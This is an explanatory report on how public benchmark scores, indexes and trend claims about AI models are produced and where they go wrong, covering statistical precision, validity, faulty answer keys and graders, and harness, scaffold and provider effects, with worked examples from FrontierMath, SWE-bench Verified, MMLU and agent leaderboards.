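# Public benchmark aggregates and secondary statistics as evidence of AI capability and safety gains

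## From a test run to a public claim

Benchmark aggregates and secondary statistics are figures about AI systems that one party copies or computes from another party's test results. Journalists, ministries, investors and AI companies cite them as evidence that models have become more capable or safer, most without having run a test themselves. Such a figure may be a score from a developer's announcement, an index combining dozens of tests, a trend line through several years of that index, or a yearly count of accidents. All except the accident counts start with a model answering a set of test questions.

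A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI models. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and a widely used subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs and feature requests from public software projects. For each one, the model receives the code and a description of the problem and has to write a working fix. On both benchmarks, the score is the percentage of items the model gets right.

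Every benchmark also needs a harness, the software that sends the items to a model, collects its answers and scores them. Its rules can be strict. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes test results for many models, gives credit on GPQA Diamond only if the answer is written as "Answer:" followed by a letter. Blind guessing would earn 25%, yet the model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs because so many of its answers broke the format. Someone who saw only the 15% would probably take it as a measure of the model's scientific knowledge.

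For tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, the model also needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it act in several steps. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) compared two scaffolds on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark, using two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The same change of scaffold raised one version's accuracy substantially and lowered the other's. So a score on this kind of task measures the model and scaffold together, even when the table names only the model.

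After the run, someone records and publishes the result. It is a first-party result if the model's developer does this, and a third-party result if anyone else does. A useful record includes the score's provenance, meaning who produced it, when, and with what model, settings and software. Most records omit some of these details. Across the 31 reporting formats that Batzner and colleagues examined, an average of only 23% of results included the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers.

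Other people then copy the score or calculate with it, and publish the result as a secondary statistic. Some combine a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number, called an aggregate or index. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on one scale by fitting a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks. Some fit a trend to the aggregate to see how fast the best models improve. Finally, somebody makes a claim in words, for instance that AI progress is speeding up.

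### One sentence, traced back

In April 2026, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) published the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the ninth edition of its yearly survey of AI. The report's first "top takeaway" is that AI capability is accelerating. Part of the evidence is one coding result, a rise in performance on SWE-bench Verified "from 60% to near 100% of meeting the human baseline in a single year."

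A shorter version circulated at the same time. Stanford HAI's web page for the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives the rise as "from 60% to near 100% in a single year", without mentioning a human baseline. The Decoder, in *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), and VentureBeat, in *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, both printed the figure in that form. VentureBeat listed it beside results such as 74.5% on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and 74.3% on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Those are plain percentages of tasks completed, and a reader can't tell from the list that the SWE-bench figure is a different kind of measure.

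The number comes from a chart in the technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The chart shows eleven benchmarks on one axis by expressing the best model's result in each year as a percentage of a human result on the same benchmark. A value of 100% therefore means that the model matched the human baseline, not that it solved all the tasks, and 105% means that it did 5% better than the baseline.

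The plain score appears 25 pages later in the same chapter. As of February 2026, the best model on the SWE-bench leaderboard, Claude 4.5 Opus, had solved 76.8% of the tasks, leaving 116 of the 500 unsolved. The two figures are compatible if the human baseline is near 80%, in which case a 40-point rise on the chart corresponds to a rise of about 32 points in tasks solved. That is still a large gain for one year, but it is smaller than the headlines conveyed, and the final score is well below 100%.

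For its list of top leaderboard scores, Stanford HAI kept only runs in which every model used the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so that differences between scores would reflect the models. Elsewhere the chapter draws on papers, blog posts and product announcements, and Stanford HAI states that it assumes company-reported results are accurate. The choice of source affects the reported score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 77.2% or more on SWE-bench Verified in the chapter's timeline of model releases, but 71.4% in its chart of the leaderboard. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between first and tenth place on the leaderboard.

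Two yearly values give a rate of change, but it takes at least three to show that the rate has increased. The jump in SWE-bench Verified therefore cannot by itself support the acceleration claimed at the start of the takeaway. The chart includes longer series for other benchmarks, some going back more than a decade, and a case for acceleration would have to rest on those.

### Who runs tests and who collects results

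A handful of public sources supply most of the numbers in this trade, and they differ in whether they test models themselves.

- Epoch AI's benchmarking hub does both: its staff run some benchmarks with a harness called Inspect and publish logs of most of those runs, and they add outside results with a link to the origin of each.
- Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models and the services that host them, runs its own tests and combines the scores into an index.
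- LMArena, now called Arena, collects votes of its own: visitors compare two models' answers to the same prompt without knowing which models wrote them, and Arena turns the votes into ratings of the kind that chess players have.
- Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has hosted both sorts of leaderboard: its Open LLM Leaderboard ran models through one common harness, while its Community Evals, which opened in February 2026, puts scores that others submit on a model's page, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*.
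- The Every Eval Ever repository runs nothing and collects everything it can, by May 2026 more than 200,000 results on 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.
- Stanford's AI Index collects scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company disclosures.

An organization that publishes benchmark results can vouch for the settings of tests it ran itself, but for results it collected from others, it can vouch only for having copied the numbers correctly. Epoch AI says it is confident in the results on its hub that come from its internal runs. For most outside results, it relies on leaderboard maintainers to have checked what developers submitted.

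### How precise one score is

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Even a flawless run has limited reliability, because a benchmark has a limited number of items. People who quote a GPQA Diamond score usually want to know how a model does on hard science questions in general, but the benchmark's 198 questions are only a sample of those. With 198 other questions of the same kind, the score would have been slightly higher or lower.

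The standard error estimates how much. Count each item as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets a share p of such questions right, the variance of a single item is p(1 − p). The average of n independent items has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model that scores 85% on the 198 questions, p(1 − p) is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Dividing by 198 gives 0.000644, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points (five questions). A range of two standard errors on each side, which would contain the true value about 95 times in 100, runs from roughly 80% to 90%. The standard error is largest for a model that gets half the items right (3.6 points on this benchmark), and halving it takes four times as many items. For the 76.8% score on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified,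 the standard error is 1.9 points.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. If several questions share a passage or a piece of code, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, and the real error is larger than the formula gives. The error bars in Epoch AI's charts extend one standard error on each side, so they contain the true value only about two times in three. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which averages out the luck in a model's answers but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 questions.

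The formula does not account for differences in how people run a test. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024. Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. If both used the same 198 questions, as the shared name implies, the choice of questions cannot explain any of the ten-point gap. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but could not find out which ones, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature.

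### What a score is evidence of

A score can be highly reliable and still fail to support the conclusions people draw from it. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity depends on the claim as much as on the test. Suppose that a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is fairly good evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because expert reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and a grasp of one's own thinking, which Olympiad problems do little to test.

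Salaudeen and colleagues describe the difference with two terms from psychological testing. A criterion is something we can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a given textbook. A construct is an abstract property, such as mathematical reasoning, that we can assess only through indicators. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more separate evidence it needs.

Launch announcements routinely move from a test result to a broader claim. Anka Reuel, a co-author of that paper, criticized one example in a talk, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it listed a GPQA score of 87% under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. Reuel objected that GPQA has only multiple-choice questions, covers only three sciences, and can be answered correctly without reasoning. A reader might take the heading to mean that the model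 can write a research paper or only that it can help with school homework, and the 87% supports those two claims to very different degrees. Her objection to the heading is convincing, but it doesn't apply to the narrower claim that the model answers hard science questions better than a model that scores 60%.

Salaudeen and colleagues defend such narrower statements, arguing that a test that fails to capture reasoning may still support a smaller claim and that discarding it would waste evidence. They also cite research in which new training methods that raised scores on several benchmarks tended to help on new tasks too. Salaudeen, Reuel and two of their co-authors condensed the argument for officials in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), whose main advice is to ask what somebody claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

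### Who uses the figures

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks are among the indicators officials use to decide whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a classification that brings heavier obligations for its developer. Buyers look at benchmark tables to decide which model to try. Developers use scores to steer training and allocate money and staff, and according to Stanford HAI, benchmark claims also influence where investors put their capital. Forecasters extend the trends into coming years. Safety teams compare results on tests of dangerous skills with thresholds in their company's rules to judge what protections a model needs before release.

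These users can tolerate different errors. A buyer choosing between two models needs to rank them correctly, so an error that raises both scores equally does no harm. The same error does harm a regulator who compares a model's score with a fixed threshold, because the decision depends on the score itself. A forecaster can tolerate scores that are ten points too high every year, since a constant error doesn't change the slope of the trend. For a safety team, the direction of the error matters most. If a weak scaffold or a formatting rule makes a model score too low on a test of dangerous skills, the company may release the model without protections it needed.

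## Errors in questions, answer keys and grading code

A model can answer a benchmark question correctly and still lose the point if the answer key is wrong, the question is badly worded, or the grading code rejects a correct answer. Recent audits have found such faults in one or two percent of items on one well-known benchmark and more than 40% on another, so their effect on a reported score ranges from negligible to very large.

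### The FrontierMath correction

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024, is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop it, and OpenAI funded it. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, added later, contains research-level problems. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program compares this with the stored answer. Answers are typically large numbers or mathematical expressions, so lucky guesses are rare. There is no partial credit, so one error in the problem statement, the stored answer or the checking script can cause a correct solution to score zero.

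Epoch AI's early estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath were low. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, October 2025) gave the original estimate as 7%. By then, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but it assumed 10% in its calculations to be conservative.

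On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it released a second version on June 12. According to the changelog on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, about four times the earlier figure.

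Reviewers can only count the errors they notice. If the 2024 problems had the same error rate as the later set, the second reviewers caught roughly one error in eight. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the set grew in the meantime and the standard for an error may have changed. It is still a reason to treat an error rate from human review of very hard questions as a minimum.

The low estimate also affected what Epoch AI concluded about the models. In the October 2025 analysis, it pooled all its runs on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and found that at least one model had solved 57% of them at least once. It guessed that further attempts would not raise this above 70%. Allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that current models could not solve the remaining 20%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and the model solved none. But the later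 audit found faults in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, leaving 57% sound. If models could never get credit for a faulty problem, they had already solved nearly all the sound ones. This probably overstates their success, because a model's answer can sometimes match the key of a faulty problem, but at least part of the apparent limit on the models came from faulty problems.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores on the new version were "higher across the board" and that the ranking of models was similar. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Up to 19 of the 48 private problems on the old Tier 4 were faulty. If models never received credit for those, none could have scored much above 60%.

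OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has scores on both versions, which can help check how much of the rise came from the corrections. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, puts the model's Tier 4 score at about 35.4% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one. The second figure is third-hand, since it comes from LM Council, another aggregator. Both figures match whole numbers of problems, 17 of 48 and 29 of 40. The new version has 41 private problems, so one apparently went unscored.

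Digital Applied attributes the near-doubling mostly to the corrections. They can explain the whole rise only if Epoch AI removed none of the 17 problems GPT-5.5 had solved before, and the model solved those 17 again, all 12 corrected problems and no others. That would give the reported total of 29.

A less extreme assumption leaves part of the gain unexplained. If faulty problems never gave credit, GPT-5.5 had solved 17 of the 29 sound problems on the old version, or 59%. If it did equally well on the corrected problems, its new score would also be about 59%. The corrections would then explain about 23 of the 37 points, and about 14 would need another cause. Some of those 14 could be due to luck, since a model's results vary between runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* newsletter reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs but eight different problems in total. The corrected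 problems may also be easier than the rest, or the settings may have changed.

Other published figures suggest that the corrections don't explain the whole increase in scores. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives GPT-5.5 about 75% on the new Tier 4, which would take at least 30 solved problems, one more than the corrections can explain. For the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro, LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that collects other people's results, lists 39.6% (19 of 48) in April 2026, and Digital Applied gives 78.0% (32 of 41) on the new version. The corrections could have raised the April count to 31 at most. LLM Reference doesn't record who ran the April test or which harness they used, so a change of evaluator may explain the difference.

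The new version seems much sounder than the old one. By October 2026, LLM Reference listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, copied from Epoch AI's data. Guessing rarely works on this benchmark, so a perfect score is good evidence that the answer keys are right, unless the model had seen the answers. OpenAI does have access to part of the set. As of November 17, Epoch AI had listed no further corrections.

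### Targeted and random audits

An audit's error rate depends heavily on which items the auditors examined. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, covered the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because models are far more likely to fail a task with a broken test. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%.

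The 82 broken tasks would limit a model that hadn't seen the original fixes to about 84%, not far above the 76.8% that led the leaderboard that month. A model that has memorized those fixes could score higher, because it can pass tests that reject every other correct solution. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

Researchers can also look for wrong keys by finding questions where models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, did this for MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and it differed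 from the key. Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in 61 of them, and in one of the other two, none of the choices was fully correct.

One question asked how US net exports and GDP change when somebody imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were correct, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

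MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, independently confirmed 34 of the 63 wrong keys. The other 29 rest on Yue and Vance's own judgment. In the MMLU-Redux review, described in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators checked 100 random questions from each subject covered, marked the faulty ones and suggested the right answers.

The comparison with MMLU-Redux also shows that the method misses many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 of the 5,406 keys, and all twelve models disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases, or 40%. If the method catches the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 confirmed cases imply about 158 in total, or roughly 3% of the questions. This estimate is rough because some kinds of error are more likely than others to make every model disagree with the key. Even so, MMLU's keys appear to have a far lower error rate than FrontierMath's did.

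*SALUS* (2026) avoids selection bias by manually reviewing 200 tasks drawn at random from a set of 1,534 in BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns a question in ordinary English into a database query. The review found errors in 68 tasks, which gives an estimated error rate of 34% for the whole set, with a standard error of 3.3 points. The BIRD team published its own corrections in November 2025 after a manual review, but changed only 21 of the 68 faulty tasks. The other 47 were unchanged, so at least 23% of the sample was still faulty after the update.

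*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, combines both designs. Its auditor, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, judged 612 answer keys without seeing any model's answers. These covered 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models got wrong, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve got right. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then examined all 136 flags, of which 125 survived. Among the 445 disputed questions, only 4 of the 60 surviving flags marked a key as plainly wrong. The rest were for ambiguous questions, a second answer just as good as the official one, or outdated answers. "Error rate" can therefore mean different things in different audits. An AI auditor may also share blind spots with the models it is helping to assess. The flagged questions are now public so that clinicians can review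 them.

The choice of which questions to audit also biases the corrected scores. If auditors mostly examine questions that models fail, they mostly remove failures, and scores go up. They rarely find questions where the models and the answer key give the same wrong answer. The medical study used the 60 questions that all the models got right as a control, but many audits have no control.

### What wrong keys do to a reported gain

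Suppose that a share e of the items is faulty and that nobody can get credit for these. A model that would solve a share p of the items on a sound version of the benchmark then gets the score

s = (1 − e) × p

Even a perfect model, with p = 1, scores only 1 − e, which is the ceiling. If a newer model improves on an older one from p₁ to p₂, the reported gain is

s₂ − s₁ = (1 − e) × (p₂ − p₁)

so it shrinks by the same factor. With 40% of the items faulty, a model that improves from 50% to 60% appears to go from 30% to 36%, and a 10-point gain looks like 6 points.

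Now suppose that the maintainers correct the benchmark after testing the older model and before testing the newer one. The reported gain becomes

p₂ − (1 − e) × p₁ = (p₂ − p₁) + e × p₁

In the example, the score rises from 30% to 60%, with 10 points coming from progress and 20 from the correction. A chart that plotted both versions as one line would show slow improvement as models approached the ceiling and then a sudden acceleration.

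The extra jump, e × p₁, is larger for a better model, so adding a fixed number of points to all the old scores won't correct the series. The reliable fix is to rerun the old models on the corrected benchmark. Epoch AI did this for GPT-5 Pro, which scored 13% on the old version of Tier 4 and, according to LLM Reference, 19.5% on the new one. Its score rose by about 7 points, while GPT-5.5's rose by 37. The gap between the two models more than doubled, from about 22 points to 53, although neither model had changed.

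Old scores can stay published after a benchmark is corrected. In October 2026, LLM Reference still ranked GPT-5.5 Pro eleventh with its old score of 39.6%, in a table where nearly all the other scores came from the corrected version. Digital Applied gives the same model 78.0%, which would have tied it for seventh.

A smaller gap between models is also harder to distinguish from chance, because the standard error depends mainly on the number of items and shrinks much less than the gap. To detect the same true difference when 40% of the items are faulty, a tester needs roughly 2.8 (1/0.6²) times as many items. For example, in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded models' answers, including those on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had nearly tied, at 47.3%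 and 47.0%. After the audit, they scored 78.7% and 75.7%.

In the same study, scores rose even more on three benchmarks built from public sources, by an average of 46 points, after the researchers removed flawed questions and repaired the grading. They traced 148 of the 152 cases they examined to faults in the benchmark or the grader and only four to the models. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade answers by fixed rules, most of the faults were in the grader. On UGPhysics, which also uses a language model as a judge, 18 of the 22 faults were in the benchmark itself.

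Even a few wrong answer keys matter when scores are high, especially for claims about failure rates. Suppose a model's true failure rate falls by half, from 10% to 5%, on a benchmark where 5% of the items are faulty and always marked as failures. The reported failure rate falls from 14.5% to 9.75%, a reduction of only about a third. Someone who attributes all the reported failures to the model would underestimate the improvement and overestimate the remaining work.

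The formula assumes that faulty items never give credit, but some faults give credit to wrong answers. If a model gets credit on a share q of the faulty items, its score is

s = (1 − e) × p + e × q

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks, which test models that act in several steps. On one of them, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. This fault creates a floor on scores instead of a ceiling, and it helps weak agents most. If q is the same for every model, the reported gain is still the true gain multiplied by 1 − e. If newer models pass more of the faulty items, for instance because developers trained them on similar tests, q rises and the reported gain includes points that don't reflect ability.

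Defenders of flawed benchmarks argue that errors usually affect all models, so the ranking still holds. Digital Applied makes this argument about FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's finding that rankings were similar after the correction supports it. *From Small to Large* also supports it. Removing the 125 flagged medical questions raised every model's score by two to three points, and the only change in the order of the twelve models was that two were no longer tied.

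This defence works for a buyer, who needs only the ranking. But a statement that GPT-5.5 could solve 35% of a set of research-level problems was off by a factor of about two, regardless of the model's rank.

### When the grading software fails

A model can also lose points on a sound question because of a recording error, which is a wrong value introduced when software or people grade, log or copy a result, or match it to a model. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page documents a faulty grader that had rejected correct answers to one problem. The January 2026 fix gave five OpenAI model configurations one more solved problem each, worth 2.1 points.

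When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 problems ran into network errors or timeouts. Epoch AI scored these anyway, and its scoring generally marks such answers as wrong. Grok 4's published score was 2%, or one solved problem. Without these failures, it could have solved up to nine, or 19%. The stated uncertainty of 2 points doesn't cover this possibility, but Epoch AI published the number of failed requests next to the score, so readers can allow for it.

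Even when answers are graded correctly, a score can be attributed to the wrong model setting. Epoch AI meant to run GPT-5 at "high" reasoning for its October 2025 analysis, but a bug caused all 32 attempts to run at "medium". Epoch found and disclosed the mistake. It made little difference in this case because the two settings scored 27% and 25% on the standard scaffold.

Tests of agents leave more room for such errors, because the grader often has to reconstruct what happened over dozens of steps. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed the results of two public leaderboards from their published files, without running any agent. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares agents by cost as well as accuracy, and τ²-bench tests customer-service agents. Liu found four errors, none of which produced an error message or an implausible number.

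Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Liu expects more elsewhere because each error came from a sensible design choice that interacted badly with another component, and other pipelines combine similar components. This expectation is plausible but untested. The three HAL errors themselves are better supported. Liu reported them on September 3, 2026, and a HAL maintainer replied on October 7 that the team had reproduced all three on its own archive.

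**Costs counted twice.** HAL records each call to a model with tracing software. When one program calls the model through another, the log can contain two nested entries for the same response, and HAL's code added up both. The reported cost was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. The leaderboard lists one airline run with Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, but it cost $74.99. The error distorted comparisons between agents because it depended on the scaffold and the model's provider. An agent could look twice as expensive as another that had spent the same amount. A new model could also seem to have halved the cost of a task only because its calls were routed differently through the software. HAL now warns on its benchmark pages that some costs are too high and that it has not yet recalculated them.

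**Ungraded episodes.** The second error concerns TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark on HAL in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. The grader runs only if the agent hands the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. HAL's general-purpose scaffold, the Generalist, typically sends one last message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader never runs and HAL records the episode as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of the episodes from Tool-Calling, a scaffold designed for this benchmark, but on only 51% of the Generalist's.

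Liu graded the missing episodes with the benchmark's own rule. On the 41 of 50 tasks that involve the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and across nine models it went from trailing Tool-Calling by 13 points to tying it. Among the 27 runs, 48 of the 351 pairs changed order.

The tie needs a qualification because most of the extra points come from tasks that only require the agent to look something up. The benchmark passes these whenever the database is left unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also pass. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. That gain is more convincing because Liu found that the agent itself had made the required change in all 23 newly passed episodes.

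Missing grades can also create an apparent gain between models. With the Generalist scaffold, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 18% in the published results and the newer GPT-5 scored 34%, nearly twice as high. With every episode graded, they scored 38% and 43%. Each figure comes from 82 episodes, so a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. In response to Liu's report, HAL now marks the Generalist's airline scores as lower bounds that readers shouldn't compare directly with Tool-Calling's.

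**Grader actions in the agent's log.** TAU-bench's grader checks whether an agent left the database in the right state by carrying out the correct actions itself and comparing the results. It runs in the agent's software environment, which adds both sets of actions to the same list, and HAL saved that list as the log of what the agent had done. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline logs. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the log showed a complete correct solution.

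This error didn't change any scores, but it affects statistics computed from the logs, such as how many steps an agent needs. It could also mislead a developer who trains a model on the logs. When Liu replayed the stored actions for tasks with at least two correct actions, the outcome matched the recorded grade in 70% of cases, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions. HAL has left the archived files unchanged but added a notice with instructions to remove these actions. Liu also reported the cause to TAU-bench's maintainers, who had not replied by November 3.

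Liu's own audit also contained an error. The first version checked for the grader's actions only at the end of each log, but in some logs they appear in the middle, so it counted 73 graded episodes of the Generalist as ungraded. Liu published corrected figures in November.

The maintainers of τ²-bench provide a command that regrades saved runs under new grading rules, so that old and new results stay comparable. Liu applied several versions of the grading software to the same files and found that the effects of changing versions differed by domain.

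- For the banking tasks, the maintainers had announced that scores would change and published them before and after. The changes moved scores upward only, as the maintainers had predicted, but they still reversed 4 of 136 pairs on the leaderboard. Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- For the airline tasks, the maintainers had changed the pass criteria of 14 of the 50 tasks and listed the changes without warning that scores were no longer comparable. In four older files, 77 of 800 results flipped, some in each direction, and models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points.
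- For the telecom tasks, the command failed to recognise the name of one type of agent and rebuilt the test environment without the tools that the agent had used. Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command gave warnings about individual tool calls but still printed a final score.

The banking case is the least worrying of these, since the maintainers improved the grading and told readers what to expect. It is still a reason not to compare ranks across versions, because a model can gain four places without giving any new answers. The maintainers have since moved τ²-bench 2.0 results to a separate tab and warned readers not to compare them with older results. As of November 3, 2026, they had not replied to Liu's report, and an outside contributor's fix for the telecom fault was still awaiting their approval.

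## Why scores from different sources often cannot be compared

In 2023, readers could find two MMLU scores for Meta's language model LLaMA 65B, 63.7% and 48.8%. Batzner and colleagues trace the difference to the harness. The higher score came from Stanford's HELM harness and the lower one from EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness. A rival model with a score of 55% would have looked better or worse than LLaMA 65B depending on which score it was compared with.

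### Prompts and temperature

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes four public code libraries that each run GPQA Diamond differently, even though it is one of the simpler benchmarks to run. EleutherAI's library prompts the model to think step by step and uses a default temperature of 0 for models accessed through an API. OpenAI's simple-evals specifies the format of the response's last line, uses a temperature of 0.5 and gives some models a system prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss library uses a temperature of 1.0 and no system prompt. Groq's openbench uses nearly the same prompt as simple-evals but omits the instruction to think step by step.

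Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures to see whether these settings affect scores. The average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the implementation stayed the same. With only 198 questions, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of two or three points, so it mainly rules out a large one.

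Epoch AI reports that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match those of independent testers. In 2024, the two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by ten points. According to Epoch AI, prompts used to matter more, but they usually have little effect on simple benchmarks now that models reason at length before answering.

### Scaffolds and connections

Scores on tests of agents depend heavily on the setup. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's score by up to 11% and the score of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

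The choice of scaffold can change a comparison between models. On CocoaBench, which tests agents on digital tasks, Batzner and colleagues list GPT-5.4 at 45.1% with the scaffold OpenClaw and 36.6% with Cocoa Agent. They list Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 34.0% with OpenClaw and 25.5% with Claude Code. GPT-5.4 leads by 11 points when both models use OpenClaw. The lead shrinks to less than 3 points if its Cocoa Agent score is compared with Sonnet's OpenClaw score, and grows to nearly 20 if its OpenClaw score is compared with Sonnet's Claude Code score.

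Evaluators can compare models by giving them all the same simple scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, but to measure the most that current AI can do, they have to use leading products such as Claude Code. Epoch AI warns that customizing the setup for each model makes direct comparison difficult, because the evaluator may tune the setup to the benchmark.

Evaluators also sometimes run only part of a benchmark. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

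Scores can also depend on the API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a model. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses API. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on TAU-bench between its own interface and the Chat Completions format, which most providers support.

### The same model from different providers

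Many companies ("providers") can host an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs each. Every model's score differed between providers, by varying amounts.

Many of the failures had little to do with scientific knowledge. Some providers refused requests when too many arrived, returned empty answers, or cut answers off before they reached the advertised maximum length. The model gpt-oss has three levels of reasoning effort, but when Epoch AI used Amazon's hosting service through the intermediary OpenRouter, the chosen level did not get through, and all three performed the same. Someone with only those results might conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help the model.

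In its experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. On its public hub, it normally resolves such errors before publishing a score, so the experiment indicates what can happen to a less careful evaluator and probably overstates the provider effect in Epoch AI's own published scores. Providers also handled the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators want to test new models quickly, so a model's earliest scores may be too low, and a later retest may show an improvement that comes only from fixes to the hosting software.

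Another cause, the programmer Simon Willison writes on his weblog, is that developers often leave others to convert a model's parameters to new formats or quantize them (store them with less numerical precision). He considers tool use especially vulnerable, because a model's tool calls depend on a particular format and small deviations can cause unpredictable failures. He suggests a standard set of tests that providers could run to check their version. One obstacle is that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0.

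Readers can rarely check whether the platform that ran a model affected its published score. In the Every Eval Ever repository, 98% of results do not identify the platform.

### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, keeps some of the games out of its public set. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, gave results for OpenAI's new model on those games under two harnesses.

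| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
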